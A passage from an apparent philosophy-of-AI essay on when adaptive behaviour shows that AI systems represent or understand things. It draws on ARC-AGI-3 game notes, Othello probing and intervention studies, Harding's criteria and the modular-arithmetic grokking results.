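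Astra's notes suggest how it adapted. In posts reproduced in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), ARC Prize described the notes as a compact symbolic model of the game. In one game, Astra recorded the level, the direction of a hub, the lengths of some mechanisms and what each control did. ARC Prize also reported that Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of levels, presumably with OpenAI's harness, since the lower overall score would otherwise be hard to explain. Marcus calls the system impressive but thinks the key question is how robust this ability is outside such games, where it may be harder to check whether an idea worked.

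A model that completes the games can use what it has learned about a control to solve different levels, as the flexible-use condition requires. It must also drop a wrong guess when an action has an unexpected result. This is close to what the revision condition requires, although that condition concerns signs that have stopped being reliable, and the guess was wrong from the start. AutumnBench's questions about changed rules test revision more directly.

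The origin condition is more interesting here than in the other tests because nobody told Astra what the controls did, and the games were not in its training data. If Astra records that a control turns the hub, acts on that note and keeps it because the hub turned, the note has gained its influence on later moves through Astra's experience of the game, without any change to the weights.

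## When adaptive behaviour is evidence of representation

GPT-6 Astra kept notes on each game, so testers could read what it had worked out. Most systems that adapt keep no notes, so an observer has to judge from their behaviour whether they have an internal state that represents the thing they adapted to. The observer can easily attribute a representation to a system that lacks one, because a system can also adapt to a change by responding to something much simpler or by using a suitable response stored in advance.

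### Adapting to an open window

Engineers build self-tuning controllers, which adjust their own settings according to their results. Suppose that one of these controllers has to warm a bedroom from 14°C to 20°C by seven in the morning. The room warms by 6 degrees an hour, so the controller switches the heating on 60 minutes early. Then someone starts leaving the window ajar, and the room warms by only 4 degrees an hour. After each morning, the controller applies the rule

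new lead time = old lead time + 10 minutes × (20 − temperature at seven).

On the first morning the room reaches only 18°C, so the lead time rises to 80 minutes. It rises to about 87 minutes after the second morning and 89 after the third, then settles at 90, the correct value.

The controller has adapted to the open window, but none of its states represents a window. It would have made the same adjustments if someone had pushed a sofa against the radiator. The lead time does carry information about how slowly the room warms, and earlier results set its present value, so under a teleosemantic theory it might represent the rate of warming. But the controller's success is no evidence that it tracks the cause an observer has in mind.

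Ned Block imagined a more extreme case in 1981, a machine that seems intelligent because it looks up every response in an enormous table. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe and reject the sceptical view that language models approximate this machine. Even a fixed table can adapt if its entries cover whole histories. In the earlier example, the light, the tone and the food can each be present or absent, so each trial has eight possible outcomes and twenty trials have 8²⁰ possible histories, or about 10¹⁸. A table with one entry for each history could make the same predictions as the network that keeps a score for each cue, even after a reversal, without keeping any scores.

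No finite series of behavioural tests can rule out a lookup table in principle, but such a table would be far too large to fit into a network's weights. Someone would also have had to work out its entries, probably using a model of the situation. The realistic alternative to an internal model is a smaller set of stored patterns that covers the cases a system is likely to encounter.

### What a passed test is worth

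We can measure the evidence by comparing how often each kind of system would pass the test:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | internal model) / P(pass | stored patterns).

Suppose a system with an internal model would pass a novel test 90% of the time, and one that relies on stored patterns would pass 30% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of an internal model by 3, the ratio of the two pass rates. Odds of 1 to 4 would become 3 to 4, raising the probability of an internal model from 20% to 43%.

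If the test was in the training data, both systems would pass equally often, and a pass would leave the odds unchanged. We often don't know whether it was, so suppose there is an even chance that it was, and that either system would certainly pass a test it had trained on. The chances of a pass are then 95% and 65%, and the ratio between them falls to about 1.5. Keeping a test private therefore makes a pass much more informative.

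The tests also need to vary. Three passes in independent tests multiply the odds by 27, but passing three versions of one puzzle may be little better evidence than passing one, since a stored pattern that solves one version may solve them all. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes changing features that should make no difference, such as the background of a photograph, and checking that the system's prediction stays the same. Freeborn treats this stability as necessary for showing that a system hasn't merely memorised its data. It isn't sufficient, because a program that answers "cat" to every photograph is also stable, so a tester also has to make changes that should alter the prediction and check that it does change.

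The heating controller needed several mornings to adjust. Someone who saw the open window and knew how much it slowed the heating could have set the lead time to 90 minutes at once. A quick adjustment suggests that a system has combined information about the change with information it already had. This evidence is stronger when neither the designer nor the training could have prepared the system for that particular change, because an engineer could make the controller adjust just as quickly by connecting a window sensor to a rule that adds 30 minutes.

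Errors can also be good evidence of representation. Someone who mistakenly believes the window is open may turn the heating on too early, look for a blanket and get up to close the window. All three actions would make sense if the window were open, and it is hard to explain why they occur together unless some state of the person stands for an open window. The taxi model trained on random walks made similar errors, because its illegal turns tended to be legal at another intersection that it had confused with the real one.

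### What a failed test is worth

With the same figures, a system with an internal model fails 10% of the time and one with stored patterns fails 70% of the time. A failure therefore favours stored patterns by 7 to 1, which makes it stronger evidence than a pass. But this assumes that a system with a model always uses it, and people don't always use what they know. Someone whose office has moved may drive to the old building out of habit. A system that uses its model half the time and stored patterns the other half will fail 40% of the time. A failure then favours stored patterns by only 1.75 to 1.

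Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which researchers found the unused ability. Language models were less likely to accept the argument "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than a similar argument about edible fruits, although both are logically valid. The researchers identified a mechanism inside the models that processed the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the sentences outweighed it. Someone who saw only the models' answers might have concluded that the models had no means of following the logic.

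One could excuse any system's failures this way, by saying that it has a model it never uses, so the excuse needs independent support. A good theory might predict when the system will fall back on its habits, or researchers might find the model by examining the system's internals.

### Reading a board from activations

Kenneth Li has compared the Othello network to a crow that sits outside a window while two friends play the game and call out their moves. The crow begins to call out its own moves, and nearly all of them are legal. The friends find two kinds of seeds on its perch, laid out in a grid that matches the board. They rearrange some of them, and the crow's next call is legal only on the rearranged board. Finding the matching seeds corresponds to probing a network, and moving them to an intervention.

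In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares. The move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it was recalling whole games, they trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02% on test sequences, none of which were in its training data.

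To build a probe, researchers record a network's activations at many points and label each record with the fact they want to detect, such as whether a certain square is empty, black or white. They train a separate classifier, the probe, on some of these records and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates only a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, as the light-and-tone unit did with its inputs. Linear probes for black and white discs were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with one more layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%. Neel Nanda's team later found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

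*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* raises the possibility that a powerful probe recovers the list of moves from the activations and then works out the board itself, although the network never does. As a check, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves. That probe was wrong about 26% of the time. The probe's success on the trained network therefore depended on something that training had added.

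Even so, the network might make no use of what the probe finds. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the objection that correlations are easy to find. Beckmann and Queloz consider a similar worry, that someone could train a classifier to find jet streams in a climate model's numbers even if the model had no variable for a jet stream. They reply that the Othello network is different partly because a linear probe can read the board from it so easily, which suggests that the network has organised the information square by square. This is a reasonable point about how the network stores the information, but it doesn't show that the information affects its moves.

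### Changing the encoded board

To find out whether it does, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the network's activations until their probe gave a different reading for that square, for example black instead of white. They repeated the adjustment at several successive layers, because later layers partly restored the original board. They did not change the list of moves given to the network.

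The team then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight choices and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. In 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the team left the activations unchanged. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

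The impossible positions are especially informative because no training game could have contained them. A network that relied on memorised sequences would not be expected to choose the right moves for them. The adjustments also targeted the probe's reading of one square, not the moves, so the team did not simply push the network towards the answers they wanted. The experiment reverses Ganson's thought experiment, which changed only the information that a state carried.

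Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy under an unsupervised method (one that needs no labelled examples). They also learned very similar features. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small network.

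The evidence that the network represents the board's spatial arrangement is weaker. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions that linear probes use for each square, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other. But Li and colleagues had already seen a jumbled version of the grid when they probed a network with random weights, so the pattern may come partly from the probing method. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this. They also did not test whether the network uses the arrangement.

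The network also has other ways of choosing moves. Nanda's team noticed that it seemed to rely less on its encoded board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough once few squares are left. In 2024 a team led by Lin found rules that apply only to particular squares, as well as "clock neurons", which track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common at that stage. The interventions show that the encoded board can control the network's moves, but not that every move depends on it.

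### Harding's criteria

In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed criteria for deciding when a pattern of activations represents a property of a model's input. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) names them as follows:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, be wrong about the property.

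Probing tests the first criterion and intervention tests the second. The edited Othello positions also seem to meet the third, because the pattern encoded a black disc where the moves had put a white one. But this mismatch is an error only if the pattern is supposed to match the game, and neither probing nor intervention can establish what a state is supposed to do. On a selected-function theory, what it is supposed to do depends on training. Predictions based on the real position gave the network a lower loss, which is a good reason to think the pattern's function is to match that position.

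Yetman objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, so studying a state in one task reveals little about it in others. This is a real limitation, but it may reflect how networks work. The Othello network's internal board state guides its moves, yet the fine-tuning experiment by Vafa's team suggests that it may be of little use for anything else. A task-relative criterion lets us say that the state represents the board for one purpose but not, so far, for another. We can then apply the flexible-use condition by counting the purposes for which the state represents the board.

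Yetman also thinks that a list of criteria for diagnosing representations doesn't need to include misrepresentation. This may be right in practice, since researchers can test for information and use without deciding what counts as an error. But a state that meets only those two criteria could be an indicator that affects behaviour without ever being wrong.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben 2023) uses a similar test without the third criterion. Under this test, part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Freiesleben concludes that single units usually do badly on this test, because they respond only weakly to the concept they supposedly represent and don't play its role in predictions. This doesn't count against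 the Othello results, because the probes there read patterns spread over 512 activations.

### From representing to understanding

A system can represent something while understanding very little about it. The frog may represent its prey without knowing what flies are or why it eats them. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three levels of it in language models.

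At the first level, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that occurred in response to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. The pattern reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the bridge and described its own towers and cables. At the second level, a model connects facts about the world and keeps them up to date, as the Othello network does with its board.

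The third level requires a principle that unifies many facts. The main example is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first it memorised the training examples and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%. The team found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle, with 113 steps in a full circle, and to combine the angles using formulas such as

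cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

A turn of 126 steps around this circle ends at step 13, so the network gets the remainder without dividing. By switching off either this mechanism or everything else, the team could also follow how calculation replaced memorisation during training.

Freeborn uses the same task to explain how understanding can come in degrees. On this account, a system understands something if it has an internal model that tracks the thing without memorising it, stable rules connect the model to the world, and the system can derive roughly correct predictions from the model. Understanding increases as the model becomes more compact and its predictions hold under a wider range of changes.

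We can put rough numbers on compactness in the remainder task. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and each answer from 0 to 112 takes about 6.8 bits to record, so a complete table needs about 87,000 bits. A system that used ordinary addition for totals below 113 and a table for the other 6,328 pairs would need about 43,000 bits and a short rule. A system with the full rule needs no table. All three give the same answers, but the second has captured part of the task's structure and the third all of it.

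A stricter account would require the unity of the third system for understanding. Freeborn describes a scientific ideal in which a few principles explain many cases and evidence for one part of a theory supports the rest. Newton's laws, for instance, cover both cannonballs and planets. Freeborn argues that neural networks understand many things but usually fall short of this ideal, because their knowledge consists of separate rules that each work in a limited area. This "fractured understanding hypothesis", as Freeborn calls it, would explain why a model can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one, if a small change in the question makes it use a different rule.

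On this view, patchworks are common because training reduces errors and does little to reorganise a network once its errors are low. The remainder network was also trained with weight decay, which favoured a compact method. A designer can also build in the unity. Freeborn trained one network to fit the position of Mars in Tycho Brahe's observations directly, and another that could fit it only with elliptical orbits. The second network estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, as 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. The first predicted positions between the observations but had no orbit from which anyone could read an eccentricity. Freeborn admits that much of the second network's success came from what was built into it.

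Beckmann and Queloz find patchworks in large language models too. Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 by combining one mechanism that put the total at about 92 with others that computed its last digit, to get 95. In 2025 Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model got worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically. Beckmann and Queloz accept that some of these mechanisms amount to understanding. They add that people can override their shortcuts and look for simpler principles, and that a correct answer doesn't show which of a model's mechanisms produced it.

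It seems better to allow understanding in degrees, because requiring unity would exclude much human understanding. Freeborn's example is a physicist who catches a ball without using Newton's equations, by relying on habits that would probably fail on the Moon. Unity is still important for predicting how a system will adapt. A system that uses one rule everywhere will probably handle a new case, but if a system uses different rules for different cases, its success in some is little evidence that it will succeed in others.

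*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) suggests looking at cases where what words mean and how they usually occur together point to different answers. If a system's operations depend on what its states are about, we would expect those operations to follow the meaning. The argument about apples and institutions is such a case, because its sentences are unusual but it is logically valid. Wu offers this as a diagnostic, not a necessary condition, which is sensible because people also tend to reject valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

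Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did worse when a problem went against common associations, even though its logic was unchanged. These results are too old to be strong evidence about current models. Passing such a test isn't conclusive evidence of representation either. A simple logic program would accept the argument about apples every time, because it uses only the form of the sentences, but none of its states would be about apples. Wu's test is therefore more useful when the correct answer depends on facts about the subject as well as on logical form.

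None of these accounts makes continued adaptation a condition of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which training has fixed, from "fluid" understanding, which lets a system find a new principle when it meets a new kind of problem. They wrote in 2025 that language models usually had trouble with the fluid kind, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that judgement out of date. The remainder network has only the crystallized kind. If the correct answers became remainders after division by 97, it would still give remainders after division by 113, so it fails the revision condition completely. But it has a general method for the task it learned, which it can apply to pairs of numbers it has never seen.
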